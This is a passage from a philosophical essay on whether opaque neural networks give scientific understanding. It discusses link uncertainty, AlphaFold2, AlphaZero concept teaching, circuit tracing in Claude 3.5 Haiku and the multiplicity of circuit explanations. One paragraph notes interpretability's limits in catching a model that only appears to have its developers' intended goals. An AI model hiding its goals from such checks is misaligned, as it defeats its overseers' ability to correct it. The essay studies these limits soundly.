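The melanoma network also explains less than it may seem to. A later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022), describes it as capturing the claim that a mole would not have been a melanoma if certain visual patterns had been absent. This works as a rule for diagnosis, but a patient who removed the patterns by covering the mole with make-up would still have cancer. So on Woodward's account, the patterns don't explain the melanoma, just as Koplik spots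 don't explain a fever. The network gives good reasons for an operation, which answers the question "Why should I have this mole removed?" But explaining why the patient got cancer requires information about sunlight and damaged genes, and the evidence that makes the network so reliable is not about either.

### Is the evidence part of the understanding?

Sullivan raises the worry that, once scientists have enough evidence for the link, the evidence might constitute their understanding and make the model unnecessary. She answers that the model still explains even then. She adds that even if scientists eventually discard their models, they did not need to look inside them. Her answer defends the model but leaves open whether evidence is part of understanding or only a precondition for it.

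Some of her remarks suggest that evidence is a precondition for understanding. She says that Schelling's model can provide understanding only when scientists have removed the link uncertainty. But she also says that the stronger the connection, the greater the understanding, which is close to Khalifa's view that better evidence makes for better understanding.

Sullivan defines link uncertainty as a lack of scientific evidence, and Clark's results exist whether or not a particular student has read them. Suppose the student can explain how the coins come to separate, and believes that preferences matter in real cities because her textbook says so. Nothing in Sullivan's account implies that she would understand segregation better if she could recite Clark's findings. For an individual, then, the evidence seems to be a precondition that other people can satisfy on her behalf.

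Sullivan's examples also conflate a lack of evidence with a lack of truth. She imagines that all segregation turns out to result from institutional racism, and says Schelling's model would then explain none of it. But that explanation would be false, as Priestley's was, and more evidence would not help. The harder case is someone in the 1970s who accepted Schelling's explanation of segregation in a city where it happened to be correct. Sullivan says the model gave no understanding at that time, while Dellsén would say it could. Using a model instead of an apprentice's dream does not help settle that dispute.

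### Two kinds of understanding

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022 that her claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. Objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject, may consist partly in knowing which things tend to occur together, and a network can supply much of this knowledge. But explanatory understanding requires something close to a correct explanation, and they think our ignorance of how networks work limits this kind of understanding.

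*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) illustrates the distinction with AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century, and the network's success led to a Nobel Prize. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 proteins with known structures. Biologists who use it know far more about the shapes of proteins than they did, so in one sense they understand proteins better. But the network does not give them a mechanism for how a chain of amino acids folds. The science writer Philip Ball remarked that it evades the problem of protein folding more than it solves it.

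AlphaFold2 is a better test of Sullivan's view than her own examples, because there is plenty of good evidence connecting it to real proteins. If link uncertainty were the main obstacle, the network should have given biologists a good understanding of why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan could answer that biologists have plenty of evidence for the link between sequence and shape, and little for the link between what the network computes and the forces that fold the protein. But they cannot collect evidence for the second link until they know something about what the network computes.

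Philosophers disagree about how much researchers need to know about a network. Räz and Beisbart say that researchers have to understand which features it uses and how it combines them. Boge and Mosig think that knowing which features it uses is enough, and give an example from particle physics. Researchers had trained a network to pick out the traces of interesting particles from the background. Its performance hardly improved when they added certain physical quantities to its training data, but collapsed when they used statistics to remove all information about such quantities from the data. The network must therefore have been computing those quantities itself, and the researchers discovered this without learning anything about how it did so.

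### Does the network contain an explanation?

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, takes the objection further. He asks what it would take for a scientist who has trained a network and got a prediction from it, but knows little else about it, to understand why the predicted thing happens. To avoid relying on one theory of understanding, he combines conditions that several theories share. The scientist needs an explanation, it has to be correct or at least fit the central facts, and she has to accept it with justification and be able to draw inferences from it.

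One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as the leading European forecasting model, although their builders used almost no meteorology. Suppose they predict that Bern will be cold tomorrow. We can write the prediction as an argument, as Hempel would have:

- Today's weather is as the input data describe it.
- Tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way the networks calculate.
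- Therefore it will be cold in Bern tomorrow.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is not a known law of nature, names no cause or mechanism, and applies to too few things to unify much. It may be possible to break that premise down into others that do explain the conclusion, but someone who has only trained and run the networks cannot tell whether this can be done.

A conventional weather simulation also performs more calculations than anyone could follow, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. But meteorologists know that it contains the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general, because they put them there. Beisbart concludes that the crucial problem is our inability to describe what the network does in terms of air, heat and pressure, not Humphreys's kind of opacity. He agrees with Sullivan that people can learn about the world from a process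 whose steps they cannot follow. But unlike her, he holds that a network might track the weather perfectly, with ample evidence that it does, and still contain nothing that would count as an explanation.

A scientist may have good reason to think that a network contains the right explanation without knowing what the explanation is. Beisbart compares this to justifiably trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know how to get there yourself. Evidential and structural accounts agree that the scientist lacks understanding. EU requires her to know the explanation itself, and on a structural account she has no explanation to grasp.

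Researchers can sometimes extract an explanation from an opaque model. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of the solar system, then searched for a simple formula that matched what it was computing, and found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had assumed two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Boge and Mosig mention a method that Sebastian Wetzel proposed in 2025. It also looks for a formula equivalent to part of a network, but needs much less theory to start with. The researcher still has to choose which mathematical symbols the formula may contain, and the method can find only a limited set of equations.

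Beisbart is more optimistic about cases in which scientists run a model many times and compare the results. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a machine-learning model (not a neural network, but the same could be done with one) to reproduce changes in the earth's temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the effect of human emissions but not when they left it out, which suggests that emissions are at least a partial cause. This inference is safe only if the emissions in the model are not standing in for some other cause that the model omits, and ruling that out requires a fair amount of knowledge about the climate. The inference also doesn't show how emissions cause warming. But Knüsel and Baumberger did not need to know the model's inner workings in detail, as Sullivan's argument would lead us to expect.

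### Models that lead to explanations

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech suggest a more modest role for such models. They hypothesize that people can use a machine-learning model to understand how features in its data are related, but should not expect to learn why one feature predicts another. Sullivan answers in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that scientists seldom care about the data for their own sake and use these relations to find out about diseases or the climate. She and Insa Lawler distinguish a model that is an explanation from one that induces an explanation by leading people to a hypothesis that other research then supports.

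This removes most of her disagreement with Beisbart, who asks whether the network contains an explanation. A network that only has to induce an explanation need not contain one. But it weakens the comparison with Schelling, whose model does contain an explanation. Anyone who explains a city's segregation by its residents' mild preferences has to include the process that the coins go through, whereas a doctor who uses a hypothesis from Deep Patient to explain schizophrenia need not mention Deep Patient.

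Tamir and Shech also distinguish two possible meanings of link uncertainty. Scientists may lack evidence that a model's findings hold in the world, or the model's data may represent something other than what they want to study. Sullivan largely accepts this distinction, and gives the example of a network that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The network was very accurate, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk, but their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. A doctor who used the network to decide whom to treat might have withheld that treatment.

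More records from the same hospitals would have strengthened the evidence that asthma patients seldom died, but would not have corrected the mistake. So we need to ask what a link connects as well as how much evidence there is for it. This is not always obvious, even to the people who collected the data. Researchers who studied racial bias in American police stops had each driver's race as the officer had perceived it, but thought their results might have been more accurate if a third person had judged race from the drivers' licence photographs.

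### The cost of being wrong

Sullivan's paper on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, adds that scientists need more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A network that misreads a handwritten number does little harm, but wrongly accepting that a face reveals sexual orientation might do a great deal, since gay people suffer discrimination throughout the world and earlier theories that read character from faces were used to justify racism and eugenics.

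She argues that the more harm an error could do, the more independent evidence scientists need connecting the model to the world, and the more they need to know about how the model reaches its outputs. They need the second to be sure that the dependencies they attribute to the model are the ones it really uses. Wang and Kosinski's saliency maps showed that their network gave a lot of weight to superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle.

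This qualifies Sullivan's original argument considerably. The saliency maps revealed something about the network, and people learned from this that the link to facial structure was weak. Opacity and link uncertainty are therefore not independent obstacles, because people sometimes have to reduce opacity to find out how uncertain the link is. In her first paper, saliency maps helped to show that networks are not completely black boxes, and here the most dangerous of her three cases depends on a saliency map.

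The harm an error would do probably doesn't affect understanding itself, either. Suppose researchers have found the cause of a rash, and then learn that a drug company will act on their results tomorrow. They now have a reason to run more tests, but it would be odd to say that they understand the rash less well than before. An evidentialist might say so if she thinks that understanding requires knowledge and that higher stakes make more doubts reasonable, but a structural theorist has no reason to. Sullivan's claim is mostly about when to accept that a model can explain something, and both theorists could agree with it in that form.

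### Links without mechanisms

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. A network reveals that some things carry information about others, but we usually don't know the causal mechanisms in between, a problem Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. She argues that comparing networks with toy models like Schelling's is a mistake because it leads people to expect more explanation from networks than they provide.

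She compares them instead with phenomenological models, which describe how measurable quantities vary together without explaining what produces the pattern. A harbourmaster with fifty years of records could draw up a good table of high tides without connecting them with gravity. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that scientists can build machine-learning models with little regard for the theories of the field they use them in.

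Jensen's doubt about how-possibly explanations seems justified in the case of Deep Patient. Schelling's coins show how segregation could arise, whereas Deep Patient shows how somebody could predict schizophrenia but not how schizophrenia could arise.

The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig tell for a related purpose, shows how mechanism uncertainty can make an effective remedy unreliable. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cure scurvy, and in 1797 the British navy began giving every sailor a daily ration. There was little doubt about the link, yet for more than a century the remedy kept failing, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The failures made sense only in the 1930s, when chemists identified vitamin C. Boiling and copper had destroyed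 the vitamin, and the limes contained too little of it.

Besides mechanism uncertainty, we also face the obstacle of not knowing whether the face classifier's pattern holds for anyone other than white Americans in dating-website photos. "Link uncertainty" seems a good name for this doubt about whether there is a stable pattern to explain.

### Hypotheses from a black box

Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists didn't need to know how the dream worked, because the evidence for the ring came from chemistry. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, and scientists then test it by other means, the network's opacity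 matters about as little as how Kekulé's dream worked. Beisbart, who doubts that networks often explain anything, considers it uncontroversial that they are useful for discovery.

AlphaFold2, for example, scores its confidence in each part of a protein structure it predicts. A low score may mean that the network has predicted that part badly, but it might also mean that the part is flexible and has no single shape to predict. Guo and colleagues investigated this second possibility in 2022 by comparing the scores with computer simulations of how proteins move, and showed that the scores carry information about flexibility. They did not need to know how AlphaFold2 calculates its scores, but they did need the simulations, which already contained the relevant physics.

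Boge and Mosig insist on this second step. A plausible story about why a network succeeds is easy to invent, so they want every explanation that people derive from a network to make predictions that could turn out false. They use a measure, from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach and a colleague, of how well a hypothesis H explains a new finding e:

[P(H | e) − P(H | not e)] / [P(H | e) + P(H | not e)]

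P(H | e) is the probability of the hypothesis H if the finding e is observed, and P(H | not e) is its probability if e is not observed. The result ranges from 1, when H explains the finding perfectly, to −1, when H would have explained its absence perfectly.

Suppose a network links a substance in the blood to a later disease. One hypothesis is that the substance helps to cause the disease. Another is that doctors test for it only in people who already seem unwell. Researchers could test a random sample of the population and see whether people with a high level still fall ill more often. Assume that the chance of finding that they do is 90 per cent under the first hypothesis and 10 per cent under the second, and that the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and are the only candidates. The first hypothesis then has a probability of 0.9 if researchers find this result and 0.1 if they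 don't. The measure is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8, for the first hypothesis and −0.8 for the second.

But the substance may instead be an early effect of the disease. This third hypothesis predicts the same result as the first, so the survey results do not favour either one over the other. To distinguish them, the researchers would have to lower the level of the substance in some people and see whether fewer of them became ill. The formula measures how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis, but someone still has to check that the hypothesis would explain the disease if it were true.

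### What is left of the dispute

Much of the disagreement arises because the philosophers mean different kinds of understanding. Sullivan and her critics can all accept that AlphaFold2 has improved biologists' understanding of proteins as a subject, but has not by itself shown them why proteins fold. They can also agree that Deep Patient gives doctors leads to follow but does not explain any patient's illness. None of them thinks that accurate predictions are enough for explanatory understanding, or that scientists should accept causal hypotheses drawn from a network without independent evidence.

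They still disagree about how much one has to know about a network to get an explanation from it, and there may be no general answer. Guo and colleagues needed only the network's outputs, Knüsel and Baumberger needed to change the inputs, and the particle physicists needed to find out what information their network was using. In each case the researchers already knew a good deal about the subject. When researchers know very little, as with the causes of schizophrenia, they have less knowledge to combine with the network's outputs and so more reason to want to see inside it. Opacity is therefore likely to matter most in these fields, which are also where a network would be most useful.

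Separating the two kinds of understanding also leaves open what role the network plays once it has led people to an explanation. Suppose a network had directed the navy's doctors to vitamin C a century early, and they had then worked out how the body uses it. On a structural account, their understanding of scurvy would consist in grasping how a lack of the vitamin causes the disease, and the network would only have helped them reach that understanding. On an evidential account, the network's long record of correct predictions could still be one of their reasons for believing the explanation, and so part of their understanding, even if they never learned how the network worked.

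## Can people understand the opaque model itself?

When a network gives a patient a 90 per cent probability of infection, its owners can look up every number that went into the result. They can rerun the calculation and get the same answer, or change one weight and see what happens. The philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that neural networks are as open to explanation as anything else in science, however complicated they are. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes their argument at length and rejects it. (XAI is short for "explainable AI".)

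The argument starts from Hempel's model, in which the explanandum follows from laws and particular facts. If we replace one of the laws with a thousand more detailed laws that together imply it, the explanation is harder to read, but the explanandum still follows. Erasmus and his colleagues conclude that adding complexity never stops something from being an explanation. They leave aside whether it makes the explanation worse.

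To explain why a network labelled a picture "cat", they would list the numbers that encode the picture, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable label, which together imply the label "cat". They also apply three other standard forms of explanation. One is statistical and would cite the training process and data that made accurate answers probable. The other two are causal and would describe the network as a mechanism in which units receive signals and pass them on.

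Páez replies that the claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever actually produces the output, known or unknown, because every output has an explanation in that sense. If "explanation" means a true text that somebody could give us, he thinks the claim is false because no such text is available for deep networks.

Páez's arguments for the second point vary in strength. He says nobody can verify a network's weights, because many other sets of weights would work equally well. But the file contains only one of those sets, and the network's owner can read it, although a patient can't if the company keeps it secret. He also objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes a single artefact. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he compares a trained model to a law of nature, because it covers infinitely many possible inputs. Finally,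 he argues that causal talk about units is only an analogy, because they exchange numbers and not physical signals. This is a problem for theories on which causes transmit something physical, such as energy, but not for Woodward's, which requires only that changing one thing would change another. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues didn't use Woodward's theory.

Páez's best argument is that someone who could see all the weights still wouldn't know how to interpret them. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so a fast pulse might raise the probability of infection for one patient and lower it for another. One therefore can't study the effects of age and pulse separately, as one could if they simply added up. A printout of the network is a true text from which the output follows, so Erasmus and colleagues are right that the explanation has a standard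 form. But a doctor who read one weight per second would need twelve days for a million weights and more than 30,000 years for a trillion. Like Strevens's imaginary person, who knows that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but cannot see how, she would end up knowing only that the output follows from the weights.

This is awkward for EU, the principle that understanding why something is so consists in knowing an explanation of it. An engineer can know that the printout is accurate and, by trusting the computer, that the output follows from it. EU then implies that she understands why the network gave this patient 90 per cent, which few engineers would claim. Evidentialists can answer that they had a different kind of explanation in mind, but then they have to say what the printout lacks, and the obvious answer is a form that a person can follow.

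### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network already contains a more useful explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. They draw on Wilkenfeld, who connects understanding with compression. Compression is possible only where there are regularities. A network that does well on new cases must have learned such regularities from its training data, since a network that had only memorised the data would fail. The steps by which it applies those regularities make up its "ur-explanation", their term for an idealised account of how the network gets from input to output.

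An explanation could predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Sullivan's two programs for computing factorials, for example, always give the same answers but reach them by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to a network to the extent that it gets the intermediate results right at each layer, as well as the outputs.

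An explanation must also specify what the intermediate results represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose researchers think a pattern of activity in the hospital's network represents old age. The pattern should carry information about patients' ages. Removing it should make the network's predictions worse, which would show that the network uses the information. And copying the pattern from an old patient's case into a young patient's should make the network predict as if she were old.

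Some patterns might meet the last two conditions without standing for anything that humans can think about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. An alien concept matters to the network's behaviour, but no human could ever learn it. This distinguishes it from a merely unfamiliar concept, which people can learn with effort or good teaching. If a network depended mainly on alien concepts, a true explanation of its outputs would exist, but nobody could understand it.

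They call the hope that this will not happen the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, everything important to such a system's behaviour is humanly understandable, and in its weak form most of it is. They offer no argument for either form, and say researchers should consider changing direction if the weak form is false. The principle applies to people who have plenty of time, memory aids and concise explanations. The concise explanations matter most, because with enough time and paper anyone could work through the printout.

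### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for alien concepts because computers play it better than any human and puzzles can show whether someone has learned an idea. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached that level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside the network, so at least some of what it had learned was not alien.

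Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans did not have. Each chess position produces a pattern of activity in the network, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with inferior sequences it had also considered. They searched for directions that involved as few of the network's units as possible and along which the preferred sequence scored consistently higher, or consistently lower, than the others. Each direction was a candidate concept, meaning roughly an idea behind a plan.

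For each candidate direction, the researchers first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned the concept could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns that AlphaZero's games produce in the network than from those that human games produce, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

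Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, agreed to be taught the concepts. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

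| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, the natural move was to bring a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the advance of an enemy pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster who missed this called it clever, and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

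The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but it is less certain than they suggest. They describe the study as a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for stranger moves. Ruling this out would require showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions. The researchers made that comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions, but not when teaching the humans.

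The experiment also couldn't have found many alien concepts, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn quickly from examples. The rejected candidates weren't necessarily alien either, since many were probably ideas that humans already have or quirks of a single position. Even a failed lesson is weak evidence that a concept is alien, because more examples might have helped. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept about valuing space on the board over captured pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, though without seeing all the ideas behind it, and rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards.

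The study shows that the best human players can probably pick up some ideas that are rare or absent in human chess. But they mostly understood the chess rather than AlphaZero. They could see from the board why a bishop move was strong without knowing anything about how the network came to prefer it. Schut and colleagues admit it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. A player who solves the new puzzles may therefore be like the man with the orrery, who can apply what he has grasped without being able to say what it is.

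### Tracing a computation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand the network itself. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms humans can understand. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, and circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task. They then interfere with a circuit to see whether the network's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

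In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its individual units are hard to interpret because each responds to several apparently unrelated things. This may happen because the model represents more concepts than it has units. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement approximately reproduces the original's activity using 30 million components, called features, that are easier to interpret. Few features are active at a time, and the researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

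For a given piece of text, researchers trace which active features strengthen which others and draw the result as a graph. They add nodes for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, remove the parts that hardly affect the output, and group similar features by hand. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by suppressing or boosting features in that model and observing the effects.

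When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. According to the graph, the model took both steps, although it also used a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that led it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

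This explanation does well by both evidential and structural standards. It has few enough parts that a reader can follow it and use it to predict what would happen with another state. The researchers also have good evidence for it, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model answered "Sacramento" when they changed Texas to California. Some of their other checks are weaker because, depending on where they intervene, the method itself can guarantee that some features respond as the graph predicts. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

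They also studied a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, and altering them there changed how the second line ended. The model had apparently chosen a rhyme in advance, though the researchers had expected it to improvise. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

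Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what was happening in the model. The experiments on zippers and brain scans showed that a feeling of insight is poor evidence of understanding, so the interventions are more convincing than the researchers' satisfaction. For the other three quarters, the replacement may have missed important features, the graph may have been too tangled to read, or the features may have stood for something that nobody could name. Only the last possibility would suggest alien concepts.

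In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that methods for explaining models have fallen behind what the models can do. They call this the interpretability gap and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers can now extract features from models with billions of weights, but Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that tests of behaviour miss, such as a model that only appears to have the goals its developers intended. They list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. They also describe known faults in sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features. These can produce duplicate features, and they can find different features when rerun from a different random starting point.

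### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Finding different features each time would matter less if they all led to the same explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations, which nobody can do for a language model.

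One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round. To explain the network, one has to say which method it uses and which units carry out each step.

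Researchers can start by finding a circuit that does the task without the rest of the network, and then work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activity, or more than 45,000 in all. Alternatively, researchers can start with a possible method for computing the answer and look for units whose states match its steps. They test the match by swapping internal states between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the method predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two methods this way. Both passed perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to locate these methods in the network.

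A simple case shows how one unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we set a threshold between 0 and 1, the unit seems to detect whether at least one input is 1. If we set it between 1 and 2, the unit seems to detect whether both are. As long as we can label the other units to match, the test favours neither threshold. The unit is actually adding its inputs, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only interpretations in terms of logical operations such as "and" and "or". Some of the conflicts they found may therefore arise because the allowed interpretations left out operations such as addition.

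The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation of the first kind, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one of the second. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why.

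Part of the problem is that the first approach tests whether a circuit could do the job alone, not whether the network actually uses it. A stricter test would also require an account of the rest of the network and a reason for leaving out each part. Méloux and colleagues recommend research in this direction. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

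On evidential accounts, a researcher needs good reason to believe her explanation, and the result shows that a passed test may not give her one. The weight of evidence that a test provides for one explanation over another is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the outcome under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If both explanations predict that the network will pass, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A researcher who has found one of the 45,000 interpretations and seen it pass has no reason to prefer it to the others. By Khalifa's standard, she has not compared it with its rivals, and she could easily have come to believe a different one.

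It also weakens an argument by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. They say it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted a network's activity at every layer and survived interventions without being roughly faithful. They borrow this from philosophers who argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. But in these small networks, thousands of conflicting explanations pass tests of this sort, so it is no miracle when an unfaithful one passes. A network may well have a single ur-explanation, as they claim, but passing the usual tests does not show that anyone has found it.

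Structural theorists may be less troubled by having many explanations, depending on what they think makes an explanation correct. Strevens holds that understanding requires a correct explanation. If only one of the 45,000 is correct, nearly everyone who grasps one of them has followed a tidy story about the network without understanding it, much as the creationists do with the Grand Canyon. But several may be correct as far as they go. Méloux and colleagues mention that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who can use either one to work out how a pendulum would swing if it were longer seems to understand pendulums. Similarly, if we only want an explanation of a network so that we can predict and control it, we may not need a unique one.

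That seems too lenient for the hospital. Two explanations that match on every tested case may give different answers about a patient unlike any in those cases, and the doctor would need to know which to trust.

### Limits of evidence and limits of grasp

On an evidential account, more testing can reduce this kind of ignorance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people who study networks are unusually well placed to do that testing. They can observe every unit exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. The patient's doctor, by contrast, cannot rerun the fever without the infection. A stricter test might eliminate most of the 45,000 interpretations in an afternoon. But in a large network nobody can list all the possible explanations, let alone test them, so researchers may never be sure they have excluded every rival. If two explanations predicted the same result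 for every possible intervention, no experiment could decide between them, though it is unclear what difference would then be left to discover.

Testing does not make an explanation easier to follow. If a network's output depends on a million small influences, all of which matter, then the best-tested explanation has a million parts. Researchers can simplify it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they removed weak connections from their graphs and grouped features by hand. On Strevens's view, this does no harm if the omitted parts make no difference to what the researchers want to explain. Otherwise, the simpler explanation is less faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that nobody interprets a network itself, only the network at a chosen level of precision.

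Automation could make the difference between the two limits more obvious. Barez and colleagues list automated discovery as one of six directions for the field. An AI system could propose and test far more circuits than any team of people, and the evidence for its explanations might become very strong. But if those explanations were too long to follow, researchers would be like mathematicians who accept the four-colour theorem because a computer has checked its many cases, and who are confident that it is true without seeing why.

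The limits on what people can understand are not always permanent. Students learn relativity, which requires concepts of time that nobody had before the twentieth century, and grandmasters apparently learned something from AlphaZero in one lesson. Better notation or teaching can make a difficult explanation manageable. But there is no general reason to think this will always work, and explanatory optimism is so far only a conjecture.

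An alien concept would show most clearly why evidence might not be enough. Suppose researchers found a pattern in the hospital's network that nobody could interpret. They could measure it in every patient's case and show that the predicted probability of infection falls whenever they suppress it. They would then have excellent evidence that the pattern is part of the reason why this patient got 90 per cent. They would also have a little structural understanding, since they could say how the output would change if the pattern were absent. But they could not tell whether the pattern would appear for a new patient without running the network.

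## What an explanation of a model must supply

Suppose a family doctor photographs a patient's mole and runs the picture through a neural network trained to recognise melanoma, which gives a 39 per cent probability that the mole is one. The doctor has no time to study the network's circuits, and researchers who did might find many explanations that pass the same tests. She needs a short explanation that helps her decide whether to order a biopsy. Evidential and structural accounts of understanding imply different requirements for what it should contain.

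### Evidence for the diagnosis

On an evidential account, the doctor needs good reasons to believe the diagnosis, and it helps to know how strong they are. Suppose that 5 per cent of the moles she sees are melanomas, and that the classifier has detected two features in the picture. One is dark streaks at the edge of the mole, which 60 per cent of melanomas have but only 10 per cent of harmless moles. The other is more than one colour, which 80 per cent of melanomas have and 40 per cent of harmless moles. (All these figures are imaginary.)

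The streaks are therefore six times as likely if the mole is a melanoma, and the colours are twice as likely. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio:

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

P(e | h) is the probability of the finding e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e | not h) is its probability if h is false. With logarithms to base 10, the streaks have a weight of 0.78 and the colours 0.30. A finding that is more common in harmless moles has a negative weight.

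To turn the weights into a probability, we start with the odds before anyone looks at the picture, 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the two findings are independent among both melanomas and harmless moles, we can multiply the odds by 6 and then by 2. This gives odds of 12 to 19, or a probability of 12/31, about 39 per cent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: −1.28 + 0.78 + 0.30 = −0.20, the logarithm of 12/19. Counting moles gives the same answer. Of 1,000 moles, 50 are melanomas, and 24 of these have both features, as do 38 of the 950 harmless moles. So 62 moles have both features, and 24 of them, about 39 per cent, are melanomas.

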